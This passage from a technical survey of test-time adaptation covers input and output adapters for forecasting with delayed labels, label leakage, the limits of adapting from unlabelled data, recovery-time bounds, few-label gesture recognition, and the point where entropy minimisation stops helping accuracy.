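The outer loop trains $\phi$ to lower the supervised loss at $\theta'$. For the ordinary parameters, ATP is the special case in which $u_\phi$ multiplies each module's gradient by a constant. A more flexible rule could shrink a step whose direction keeps changing, as GALA does, or treat a batch with skewed predictions differently from a balanced one. If the model is fixed and takes only one step, training $\phi$ needs no second derivatives of $L_u$, for the same reason as in ATP. But the optimiser has many more parameters than ATP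 has rates, so by the reasoning behind ATP's bound, learning them reliably would require more source domains.

GeneralizeFormer (2025) adapts a model at test time without taking gradient steps on it. A transformer, meta-trained on several source domains, generates new parameters for the normalisation layers and the classifier from each target batch, so the feature and output layers change together. Each batch starts afresh, so errors can't accumulate. For the same reason, the model gains nothing from earlier batches, even in a long stream of images from the same camera.

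## Input and output adapters in forecasting, where labels arrive late

Forecasting models receive labels after deployment because the true values are observed once the forecast period has passed, whereas deployed image classifiers rarely receive any. For example, every prediction in a 24-hour forecast of electricity demand can be checked against meter readings a day later. Adaptation can then use the supervised loss on past forecasts, so it doesn't need an unsupervised substitute such as entropy. However, because the labels arrive late, even the newest usable errors come from forecasts made some time ago.

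Several forecasting methods adjust both a model's inputs and its outputs, using a small module for each. DoubleAdapt trains these modules with meta-gradients, while later methods use ordinary gradients.

### DoubleAdapt

*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) predicts stock prices. The input $x$ holds 60 days of prices and trading volumes for one stock, and the label $y$ is the percentage change in its price over the next day. Every 20 trading days, the system fine-tunes its forecaster on the period just ended, whose labels are now available, and then forecasts the next 20 days.

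The market may change between the two periods. The inputs can shift, and so can $p(y\mid x)$, for example when prices that overreacted to good news drift back to normal. DoubleAdapt has a feature adapter for the first problem and a label adapter for the second. Each round has four steps:

1. **Transform the recent data.** The adapters replace each input and label by
$$\tilde x = x+\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,(W_i x+b_i),\qquad \tilde y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,(\gamma_i y+\beta_i).$$
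Each of the $N$ terms is a "head". The weights $s_i$ add up to one and depend on how closely $x$ resembles each of $N$ learned prototypes.
2. **Fine-tune.** The forecaster $F$ takes one gradient step from its starting parameters $\phi$ on the squared error over the transformed data, $\theta=\phi-\eta\nabla L(\phi)$.
3. **Predict.** The system transforms each new input in the same way and maps the forecaster's output back to the original scale:
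$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\frac{F(\tilde x;\theta)-\beta_i}{\gamma_i}.$$
4. **Update the adapters.** When the true price changes are known, a gradient step on $\phi$ and on all the adapters' parameters lowers the squared error of $\hat y$, plus $\alpha$ times the average of $(\tilde y-y)^2$.

Step 2 is the inner loop and step 4 is the outer loop, and both use labels. The test-time step here updates the forecaster's weights, whereas in Tent and MABN it updates the feature layer. The adapters change only in the outer loop.

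The mapping in step 3 exactly inverts the label adapter when there is a single head, but only roughly when there are several. For example, with two equally weighted heads, no offsets, and $\gamma$ values of 1 and 2, the adapter turns a label of 1 into 1.5, and the mapping turns 1.5 back into 1.125 instead of 1.

Zhao and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which ignores how the label adapter affects the fine-tuning step, just as it ignores the parameters of a learned loss. The adapter still learns from its role in step 3. For the missing part, Zhao and colleagues derive an estimate proportional to

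$$\big(\ell(\phi)-\ell(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the new period and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average of $(\tilde y-y)^2$. The first factor is positive if fine-tuning helped and negative if it hurt. DoubleAdapt replaces it with the constant $\alpha$, so it always pulls the transformed labels towards the originals, even after a harmful update, when the derivation says to push them away.

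### Results on the stock market

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Chinese stocks from January 2017 to July 2020. The CSI 300 contains the 300 largest companies, and the CSI 500 contains the next 500. The table gives the average daily correlation between predicted and actual price changes across stocks, and the yearly return above the market in simulated trading. All rows use the same recurrent network. C-MAML is an earlier meta-learning method without adapters.

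| Method | CSI 300, correlation | CSI 300, return | CSI 500, correlation | CSI 500, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | 0.0629 | 9.3% | 0.0669 | 12.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0633 | 11.7% | 0.0637 | 16.3% |
| C-MAML | 0.0638 | 11.2% | 0.0646 | 16.9% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.0687 | 13.0% | 0.0686 | 17.5% |

DoubleAdapt performed best on both measures in both markets with all four types of network tested. It needed 61 seconds of computing for the whole CSI 300 test period, while retraining needed 6,064.

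Zhao and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed and split the results by how much plain fine-tuning on one period had helped in the next. They call the quarter of periods where fine-tuning helped most "gradual" shifts and the quarter where it helped least "abrupt" shifts. The table shows correlations on the CSI 300.

| Version | All periods | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0633 | 0.0643 | 0.0690 |
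| Both adapters, ordinary starting parameters | 0.0659 | 0.0708 | 0.0690 |
| Meta-trained starting parameters only | 0.0658 | 0.0703 | 0.0681 |
| The same, with feature adapter | 0.0678 | 0.0740 | 0.0694 |
| The same, with label adapter | 0.0660 | 0.0714 | 0.0680 |
| The same, with both adapters, one head | 0.0684 | 0.0744 | 0.0710 |
| The same, with both adapters, eight heads | 0.0687 | 0.0755 | 0.0699 |

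The feature adapter contributes much more than the label adapter. Removing it from the full system lowers performance by 0.0027, while removing the label adapter lowers it by 0.0009. On its own, the label adapter adds only 0.0002, which may be noise. The full system's gain over plain fine-tuning was 0.0054 overall, 0.0112 in the gradual periods and only 0.0009 in the abrupt ones.

Surprisingly, the adapters achieve almost the full gain with only one head. A single head always has a weight of one, so the adapters apply the same linear transformation to every stock in both periods and can't treat the old and new data differently. The gain may come from the feature adapter learning to shrink unstable indicators, which would make any two periods look more alike.

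Freezing the adapters after their initial training also did no harm, as long as the forecaster's starting parameters kept learning. Freezing both gave the worst results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the adapters had learned recurring patterns of shift, while the forecaster had to keep adapting to new trends.

MetaDA, a successor introduced in *Incremental Learning of Stock Trends via Meta-Learning with Dynamic Adaptation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), keeps both adapters but also fine-tunes on older data. A trained network predicts a summary of the coming period from summaries of recent ones. MetaDA then finds the most similar past period and adds its data to the latest batch, unless the match looks unreliable.

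### Modules around a frozen forecaster

DoubleAdapt has to train its forecaster and adapters together. TAFAS, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, works with a forecaster that someone else has already trained. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a pair of gated calibration modules around a frozen model:

$$X'=C_{\text{in}}(X),\qquad \hat Y=F(X'),\qquad \hat Y'=C_{\text{out}}(\hat Y).$$

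$X$ is a window of recent values and $\hat Y$ is a forecast of the next $H$ values, usually for several variables. The input module is meant to make new data resemble the forecaster's training data, and the output module is meant to move the forecast towards current conditions. During use, both modules are updated by ordinary gradient steps on the errors of past forecasts. There is no outer loop to prepare the modules or the forecaster for these steps.

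TAFAS uses large matrices that link every time step to every other. PETSA, which Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, built on TAFAS, replaces them with a low-rank matrix $W=AB$:

$$X'=X+\tanh(g\odot X)\,W+b,$$

and likewise for the output. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the hyperbolic tangent limits the influence of extreme values. The loss combines a squared error that grows more slowly for outliers with terms that compare the frequencies and local shape of the forecast with those of the true series.

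PETSA used up to 33.6 times fewer parameters than TAFAS and had the lower error more often, with 127 best scores against 88, but the margins were small. In one typical case, the squared error was 0.449 without adaptation, 0.435 with TAFAS and 0.432 with PETSA. TAFAS tended to do better in two comparisons by other researchers in 2026, so PETSA's clearest advantage is its smaller number of parameters.

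### How future values leak into an update

Suppose a model forecasts the next four days at the end of every day.

| End of day | New forecast covers | Known part of the day-0 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Days 1–4 | Nothing |
| 1 | Days 2–5 | Day 1 |
| 2 | Days 3–6 | Days 1–2 |
| 3 | Days 4–7 | Days 1–3 |
| 4 | Days 5–8 | Days 1–4 |

The full error of the first forecast is known only at the end of day 4. But in an experiment on recorded data, the program already has all the values, so it is easy to update on that error too early, at the end of day 1. The model then trains on the true values for days 2, 3 and 4 just before it forecasts days 2 to 5, so it has already learned from three of the four values it has to predict. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the overlap is $H-1$ values.

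*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) measured the effect of this leak by releasing the labels for a forecast made at step $s$ only at step $s+d$. The smallest delay that avoids the leak is $d=H$, and a longer one represents the time needed to collect and verify readings. Setting $d=1$, which reproduces the leak, inflated the apparent gains of simple adapters by up to 110%. On one dataset, three adapters beat the rule "predict no change" with the leak, but none did without it.

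One safeguard against leakage is to store recent forecasts in a queue as long as the horizon, as *Learning with Calibration* (Chen and Liang, 2025) does for traffic and other sensor networks. COSA (2026), which corrects only the output, updates on each batch of forecasts before moving to the next. Fentazi and colleagues describe this protocol as free of leakage, but *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the labels for one batch can overlap with the period that the next batch covers.

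### Should a method wait for the complete label?

TAFAS and PETSA also learn from incomplete labels. At the end of day 2 in the table, they could learn from the errors for days 1 and 2 and then revise the forecast for days 3 and 4. This doesn't leak future data, because the values for days 1 and 2 are already known. Wang and colleagues still recommend using only "matured" labels, which means waiting until the whole target period of a past batch has been observed.

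Wang and colleagues argue that new values can be used as labels for an old forecast or as inputs to a new one. For example, a forecast made at the end of day 2 already includes days 1 and 2 in its input window. When they compared errors over the same future period, a fresh forecast was generally at least as accurate as an older one that TAFAS had revised. Removing incomplete labels from TAFAS changed its error very little in most cases, although the original version was often slightly better. The error increased most on exchange rates at long horizons, where it rose from 0.281 to 0.305 for one forecaster.

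Waiting for a full batch of labels delays adaptation. With 96-step forecasts in batches of 97, the first forecast's label is complete after 96 steps, but the last one's isn't complete until step 192. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this delay and suggest using each forecast as soon as its label is complete.

### Correcting frequencies and sharing corrections

Wang and colleagues' own method, Frequency-Aware Calibration (FAC), keeps a module at each end but applies the correction to frequencies. A Fourier transform (FFT) writes a window of data as a sum of waves, each with a complex coefficient that records its height and timing. FAC learns one multiplier and one offset per wave:

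$$X'=X+\tanh(g)\;\mathrm{FFT}^{-1}\big(W\odot\mathrm{FFT}(X)+B\big).$$

Multiplying by a complex number can make a wave taller and shift it in time, so if the evening peak in demand becomes higher and arrives an hour later, a few multipliers can correct much of the change. For 720-step weather forecasts, FAC has about 34,000 parameters, compared with 304,000 for PETSA and 11.1 million for TAFAS. When all three used only matured labels, FAC had the lowest or second-lowest error in most tests. FAC wasn't consistently faster than TAFAS, because the Fourier transforms take time.

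The dual-branch module of Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DBCM*, saves parameters in a different way. Most earlier methods learn a separate correction for each variable. Jeon and colleagues found that errors in different variables tend to move together, with 30% of the possible directions accounting for about 93% of the variation. If $X$ has one column per variable, their correction for column $x_c$ is

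$$W_{\text{shared}}\,x_c+U_cV_c\,x_c+b_c.$$

All variables share the first matrix, and $U_cV_c$ is a low-rank adjustment for variable $c$. A preliminary step mixes information between variables, and a gate strengthens the correction for some inputs.

Across six forecasters, six datasets and four horizons, this approach lowered squared error by an average of 6.2%, compared with 4.1% for TAFAS and 2.6% for PETSA. The average gain rose from 4.2% for 96-step forecasts to 8.9% for 720-step ones. As in TAFAS, these scores count forecasts that were revised after part of the forecast period was known, so some of the gain over the frozen model may come from those revisions.

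### Are both modules necessary?

Wang and colleagues compared each method with a version that had only the output module. For FAC, adding the input module lowered the error in 81 of 115 comparisons and raised it in 32. The input module helped in 19 of 20 comparisons on weather data but in only 7 of 20 on ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer. Most differences were small. One of the largest was on 15-minute transformer readings, where the error was 0.404 without adaptation, 0.380 with the output module alone and 0.353 with both.

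Jeon and colleagues report that each of their modules improves the forecast alone and that using both works best. Along with DoubleAdapt's ablation, this is fairly consistent evidence that adjusting the inputs improves forecasts in ways that correcting the outputs can't.

It is weaker evidence that each module repairs the shift it was designed for. Suppose a forecaster doubles its input $x$, and one module adds $u$ to the input while the other adds $v$ to the output. The forecast is $2x+2u+v$, so $u=1,\,v=0$ and $u=0,\,v=2$ give the same forecast. The labels determine $2u+v$, but not whether the input or the output had shifted. Real forecasters are more complicated, but Jeon and colleagues note that neither their work nor earlier studies directly analyse what the input module does.

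### Gains under a strict delay

Fentazi and colleagues ran the published code of TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and a fourth method, DynaTTA, letting each method use labels only after they would have arrived. All four improved on the frozen forecaster on the 15-minute transformer data. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent, and on each, at least one method was significantly worse than no adaptation. The way the forecaster had been trained changed its error by a factor of up to 25, far more than any adaptation did.

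Simple formulas often did better than gradient steps. Fentazi and colleagues built a corrector from recursive least squares, which refits a small linear correction whenever a label arrives and has no adaptation rate. It beat three of the four methods on the 15-minute data with a fraction of their computation, and a linear corrector based on earlier work beat all four.

These results don't rule out larger gains with other methods or longer forecasts. Fentazi and colleagues tested neither the dual-branch module nor FAC, and they used 24-step forecasts, whereas the dual-branch module's gains were largest at 720 steps. Still, a developer with delayed labels should try a least-squares correction first.

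### What changes without labels

None of these studies tests adapting both the input and output ends with a loss that needs no labels. The frozen-forecaster methods have no outer loop, and DoubleAdapt's inner step uses true price changes as labels. ATP's results under combined feature and label shift are closer evidence, because its inner step uses entropy, which doesn't require labels.

Delayed labels also protect against bad updates, because if the output module makes the forecasts worse, the loss rises once the true values arrive and later steps can undo the damage. Adaptation without labels lacks this protection. For example, *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lowers the variance between forecasts for slightly altered copies of the same window. If two copies give forecasts of 10 and 12, an output module could halve both to 5 and 6, which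 would cut the variance by three quarters but make the forecasts much less accurate if the true value is 11.

Adapting only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, without adding an adapter, reduced forecasting error under artificial gradual drift. On real financial data, updating only the batch statistics was more reliable, and more aggressive adaptation of the normalisation layers sometimes made forecasts worse.

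## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Even without labels, the inputs can show that the distribution has changed. Whether they also show how the model should change depends on how inputs and labels are related across domains.

### When the inputs determine the labelling rule

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) starts from a medical example. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. To make a diagnosis, a pathologist must first pick out the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes. No simple set of rules works for everyone because the measurements vary between patients, so the pathologist plots each new patient's cells and draws a boundary around the relevant group. The pathologist needs no labelled cells from that patient, because the arrangement of the cells shows where the boundary should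 go.

In general, let $P_X$ be a domain's input distribution and $P_{Y\mid X}$ its labelling rule, the probability of each label given an input. The condition is that some function $F$ gives

$$P_{Y\mid X}=F(P_X)$$

for almost every domain the model could meet. An adaptive model $f(P_X,x)$ receives the input distribution along with the input. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the adaptive model with the lowest average error across domains also matches the best possible classifier for almost every individual domain. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify ARM.

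No model can have lower error in a domain than that domain's best classifier. If $P_X$ determines the labelling rule, an adaptive model can infer the rule from $P_X$ and match the best classifier in every domain. The model with the lowest average error must then match it in almost every domain, because it can't offset higher error in one domain by beating the best classifier in another.

Covariate shift always satisfies the condition because the labelling rule never changes. Label shift satisfies it if different class frequencies always produce different input distributions. EM and BBSE also require this assumption.

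Two domains with identical inputs and swapped labels violate this condition. Suppose two companies receive the same mix of emails and sort them into folders 1 and 2, but one company puts complaints in folder 1 and the other puts them in folder 2. A model that sees only the emails has to treat both companies alike, so its accuracies at the two companies add up to 100%. A single sorted email would show which system a company uses, which no number of unsorted emails could do. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard few-shot tests have the same problem, because each task numbers its classes arbitrarily. They consider such tests outside ARM's scope, but judge that the condition holds for their own datasets and for WILDS.

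The result shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a few dozen domains will find the right $F$. It assumes that the model has access to the exact $P_X$, when in practice it has only a batch. It also assumes, as ATP's bound does, that the test domains come from the same population as the training domains.

### When a batch adds information

Even if the inputs determine the labelling rule, adapting to them may be pointless. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, asked when a batch of other inputs from the same domain improves the prediction for an input $x$. They proved that two conditions are necessary:

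- The batch reveals something about the domain that $x$ alone does not.
- The domain reveals something about the label that $x$ alone does not.

For example, a classifier of brain scans may need to work slightly differently for each brand of scanner. If the edge of every image reveals the brand, the first condition is not met and the other scans add no information. Pure covariate shift never meets the second condition, because the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the batch identifies the domain completely, the second condition is also sufficient.

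The conditions compare ideal predictors, and a network trained on clean photographs is far from ideal on noisy ones. This may explain why new batch statistics give large gains on corrupted images, even though the corruption is close to a pure covariate shift. Müller and colleagues warn that a limited model can appear to benefit from a batch even when an ideal model would not. In that case a better fixed model could achieve the same gain, which fits the results on ImageNet-C, where training on adversarial noise beat Tent on noise corruptions.

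A developer can check both conditions on labelled source domains before building an adaptive method. To check the first, they train one network to identify the domain from a single input and another to identify it from that input plus a batch, then compare the two networks' accuracy. To check the second, they compare label predictions made with and without the true domain as an extra input.

Müller and colleagues also use the batch to detect new domains. Their network summarises each batch as a vector. A vector far from those of the training batches suggests an unfamiliar domain, and the system can then switch to a more robust model. This method can't detect a new labelling rule when the mix of inputs is familiar, as with the two companies.

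### One change in the mean, two explanations

A model can also fail because it uses too little of the information in its inputs. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class. If the classes are equally common and the classifier predicts the positive class whenever the feature is above 0, its error rate is 2.3%.

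In the target domain, the batch mean rises from 0 to 0.6. A new camera may have added 0.6 to every feature, or the positive class may now make up 80% of inputs, since class means of 1 and −1 would then give $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$. Batch normalisation would subtract 0.6 from every feature in either case.

| Cause of the change | Class centres | Error before subtracting | Error after subtracting |
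|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature moves by 0.6 | −0.4 and 1.6 | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Positive class rises to 80% | −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 17.0% |

If the camera caused the change, about 21% of the negative class now lies above 0, and subtracting 0.6 fully corrects this. If the class frequencies caused it, no correction was needed, and subtracting 0.6 pushes about 21% of the positive class below 0. The resulting error is large because the positive class is now four times as common as the negative class. As in the example behind ATP's negative rates, the best threshold has moved in the opposite direction, here to about −0.17.

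Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, proved that the same correction helps in one case and hurts in the other for any two classes of this form whenever the mean moves by less than the distance from the midpoint to a class centre. They also proved a general limit on choosing between adaptation methods. If two situations produce identical evidence but call for different methods, and both are equally likely, any rule based on that evidence chooses wrongly at least half the time. If the evidence is merely similar, the error rate is at least

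$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions of evidence and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A larger network or more training can't get around this limit, but better evidence can.

In the two-class example, the rest of the distribution supplies that evidence. The variance stays at 1.25 if every feature moves, but falls to 0.89 if the positive class becomes more common. Variance isn't always enough, though. If only 20% of inputs were positive and every feature had moved by 1.2, the mean would again be 0.6 and the variance 0.89. The skew would distinguish the two cases, because the smaller cluster would be on the right instead of the left.

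The gap between the clusters is more directly useful. Inputs are sparsest at 0.6 if every feature has moved and at about −0.23 if the positive class has become more common. A threshold at the sparsest point gives an error of 2.3% in the first case and 1.8% in the second, both close to the best possible. Entropy minimisation tends to move the boundary towards such a gap because inputs near the boundary have the highest entropy, so it can sometimes succeed where matching the mean fails. But it relies on the classes forming separate clusters, with the label changing at the gap between them.

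All of this takes enough data. With eight images, the sampling error in the variance is about as large as the difference between 1.25 and 0.89, while with 100 images it is about a third of that difference. Jhawar and Wang also show that, even when every feature really has moved, subtracting the mean of $n$ inputs helps only if the shift exceeds roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n},$$

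where the class centres are at $\pm\mu$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each class. In the example, this is about 0.2 for a batch of 32.

The order of the images can also matter. Jhawar and Wang compared five options: no adaptation, new batch statistics, Tent and two newer methods. They presented the same target images once in random order and once in a correlated order, so only the make-up of the batches differed. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 cases on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126.

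They then trained rules to choose an option, using past cases in which labels had shown which one was best. On DomainNet-126, a rule based on statistics of the whole image set did no better than never adapting, with an error 1.9 percentage points above that of the best option. A rule using just 11 numbers, which describe how the model's confidence and predictions vary from one group of images to the next, came within 0.03 points of the best option. The choice was fairly easy there because correlated order strongly favoured not adapting. When they varied the conditions at random on CIFAR-100-C, a rule that used the order was 0.34 points from the best option, compared with 0.21 points for a rule that ignored it. Information about order therefore helps only when order determines which option is best.

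### Different solutions with the same entropy

Several solutions may have the same unlabelled loss. For example, swapping two classes in every prediction leaves the entropy unchanged. Adaptation avoids such a solution only because it starts from the trained model, and that starting point may not rule out less extreme alternatives.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, call this problem underspecification. They ran DeYO on images with severe zoom blur. DeYO is an entropy method that uses altered copies of images to filter out unreliable samples. Each run started from the same model and adapted to one image at a time, and only the random seed differed.

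| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The runs had almost identical entropies, but their accuracies differed by up to 12 points. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given the second-worst accuracy. The distance between the runs' final parameters was more than half their distance from the starting model, so the runs had found distinct solutions.

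This case is not typical. On the other 14 corruptions, the same method's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points across seeds, and usually about 0.1. All five runs also beat the unadapted model's 27.1%, so entropy was a useful guide for adaptation, though it did not determine where to stop.

Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, with different optimiser settings, and combining their predictions. An extra loss term keeps the copies from converging, for example by rewarding disagreement between them. On a vision transformer adapting to single images, average accuracy rose from 60.6% with DeYO to 62.2% with plain copies and 63.4% when disagreement was rewarded. More than half of that gain came from two corruptions, zoom blur and low contrast. Combining solutions makes a bad outcome less likely, but it doesn't identify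 the right solution and it takes more computation.

### How long recovery takes

If the unlabelled loss does lead somewhere useful, the next question is how much data the model needs to get there. Sun and colleagues' theorem covers one step, while Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse a whole stream of batches. Their central assumption is that, near the starting parameters,

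$$\nabla L_u(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta)\;\ge\;\kappa\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|^2-\zeta.$$

The constant $\kappa>0$ measures how strongly the unlabelled gradient points in a useful direction, and $\zeta\ge0$ allows for misalignment. When $\zeta=0$, the unlabelled and supervised gradients agree wherever the supervised gradient is nonzero.

Zhou and colleagues compare the model with $\theta^*$, the parameters near the starting point that minimise the unlabelled loss. The target is the supervised loss at $\theta^*$, written $R=\ell(\theta^*)$. Suppose the distribution shifts once and then stays the same. The recovery complexity $\tau(\epsilon,\delta)$ is the smallest number of steps after which

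$$\Pr\big(\ell(\theta_t)-R>\epsilon\big)\le\delta$$

at every later step $t$. In other words, it is how long the model takes to get within $\epsilon$ of the target and stay there with high probability.

The main theorems bound this time from both sides. For batches of size $B$, and a shift large enough to require adaptation, any method that uses only noisy gradients of the unlabelled loss needs at least on the order of

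$$\frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\kappa\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\big)^2}$$

steps. Here $C\ge1$ measures how much consecutive data resemble each other. With perfect alignment, this is proportional to $C/(B\kappa^2\epsilon)$. Ordinary gradient descent with one step per batch achieves the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, provided that $\zeta$ is small compared with $\kappa\epsilon\delta$.

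Doubling the batch size halves the recovery time, and halving the alignment quadruples it. Correlated data act like a smaller batch. If the dependence between batches falls by a factor of four with each step, $C$ is 5, so 100 images act like about 20 independent ones.

The theory extends to streams with many shifts. If the stream has $T$ batches and $K$ shifts, the share of time for which the model misses its target is at most about

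$$\delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

With 10,000 batches, nine shifts, a recovery time of 100 batches and $\delta=0.05$, this is 15%. Zhou and colleagues treat gradual drift as a series of small jumps, which increases the guaranteed error bound.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The most questionable is that the unlabelled loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, near the starting parameters, with exactly one minimum there. The five DeYO runs suggest that entropy doesn't always have this shape. The supervised loss must also be smooth and keep a clear slope until it is close to its minimum, and adaptation must stay within the neighbourhood where these assumptions hold.

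The target is also modest, because a model counts as recovered when it does about as well as the model that minimises the unlabelled loss, even if that model predicts poorly. Zhou and colleagues argue that misalignment prevents any method from reducing the error below a certain level. Their lower bound doesn't establish this, because when $\zeta>0$ it stays finite however small $\epsilon$ becomes.

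Still, their experiments support the emphasis on alignment. In a one-dimensional simulation, recovery time varied with $\kappa$ and $B$ as predicted. On CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, alignment was positive and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each dataset. When they made the stream strongly correlated, alignment became negative and Tent failed. But measuring alignment requires labels, as does checking Sun and colleagues' condition.

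### What a few labels add

Some questions can't be answered from inputs alone, so a developer may do better to ask the user for a few labels. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on electrical signals from the forearm, which can control a prosthetic hand. The signals change when the electrodes move, the muscles tire or the skin's conductivity varies.

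Ten people each performed seven kinds of grasp in ten sessions over five days. Touko and colleagues trained a small network on the first five sessions and tested it on the last five. They tried two ways of adapting the network without labels. One gradually replaces the batch-normalisation statistics with those of the new session. The other trains a small set of added weights until the feature distribution matches the one from training.

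They also tried ordinary fine-tuning and MAML, which treats each earlier session as a task. Both methods use 21 labelled gestures from the new session, about three per class, and adjust only a small set of added weights. The table gives percentage accuracy in the new sessions, first for gestures alone and then for the complete recordings, which include rest and the transitions between gestures.

| Method | Labelled gestures | Gestures only | Complete recordings |
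|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| New normalisation statistics | 0 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Feature matching | 0 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 21 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
| MAML | 21 | 80.3 | 74.1 |

On gestures alone, unlabelled adaptation adds about 13 points, and using labels with MAML adds another 10.5, which brings the network close to the 85.1% it achieves on held-out data from its training sessions. Most of this second gain comes from the labels themselves, since ordinary fine-tuning gains eight points over the best unlabelled method and meta-training adds 2.5. Labels matter less on complete recordings, where fine-tuning is only about two points better than new normalisation statistics and MAML is about six points better.

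More unlabelled data didn't close the gap. Feature matching gained about 13 points with either 21 gestures or a tenth of one. It presumably corrects for changes that affect all the signals, such as a moved electrode, but can't identify which of two similar grasps produced a given pattern. A few labelled examples can provide that information. With four seconds of grasping and four of rest for each gesture, as in the dataset, collecting all 21 would take the user just under three minutes.

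The labels need to cover every class. MAML's accuracy was about ten points lower with four labelled gestures than with seven, the fewest that can include one of each kind. With fewer than seven, feature matching without labels was sometimes better than MAML, probably because calibrating on only some kinds of gesture can bias the network towards them.

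## When the adaptation loss departs from the training objective

Labels would also show when adaptation has gone on too long. Without them, a developer sees only the unlabelled loss, which can keep falling after the predictions have started to get worse. Longer runs have shown that Tent's entropy loss needs a limit on how far it is optimized. In the original Tent paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that it needed no such limit, although they warned that too much progress on a proxy task could interfere with the supervised task. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on corrupted ImageNet images. Accuracy rose, peaked after a number of steps that depended on the images, and then fell.

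During adaptation, entropy can fall throughout while labelled error falls and then rises. Objective mismatch begins when the error starts to rise, because from then on lowering the unlabelled loss $L_u$ no longer lowers the supervised loss $\ell$. At that point the inner product $\nabla L_u\cdot\nabla\ell$ changes from positive to negative.

A one-parameter model can produce both curves. Let $\theta$ start at 0, with $L_u=\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, $\ell=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and an adaptation rate of 0.2.

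| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter $\theta$ | 0 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Unlabelled loss | 4.50 | 2.88 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Supervised loss | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

After five steps the unlabelled loss has fallen by almost 90%, but the supervised loss is higher than at the start. The middle row gives no indication that adaptation should stop at the second step.

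Press and colleagues traced the turning point in real networks to the features. They measured how tightly the test images' features clustered and how far those clusters were from each class's average training features. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Their distance from the training features hardly changed while accuracy rose but grew while it fell, and the changes in distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.79. Because Tent doesn't update the prediction head, a tight cluster in the wrong place gets the wrong label. A developer with only the model can't measure this distance, because it requires the training data.

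### Conditions that meta-training did not cover

The outer loop can align the adaptation loss with the training objective only on the domains it trains on. On other domains, the learned step may make the model worse, as it did when ATP used adaptation rates learned under feature shift on data with label shift.

Even familiar kinds of corruption can be hard to adapt to if they arrive in an unfamiliar pattern. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts*, tested several methods on streams of CIFAR-10 images that rotated through five corruptions, switching every 10, 100 or 1,000 images depending on the stream. The batch methods adapted to 64 images at a time. One of them, CoTTA, averages its updates. The table gives percentage accuracy, and its last two rows show Wu and colleagues' own method before and after its test-time steps.

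| Method | Changes every 10 images | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| ARM, batch normalisation | 64.7 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| Tent | 68.3 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| CoTTA | 67.9 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Meta-trained on sequences, before adaptation | 69.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Meta-trained on sequences, after adaptation | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.2 |

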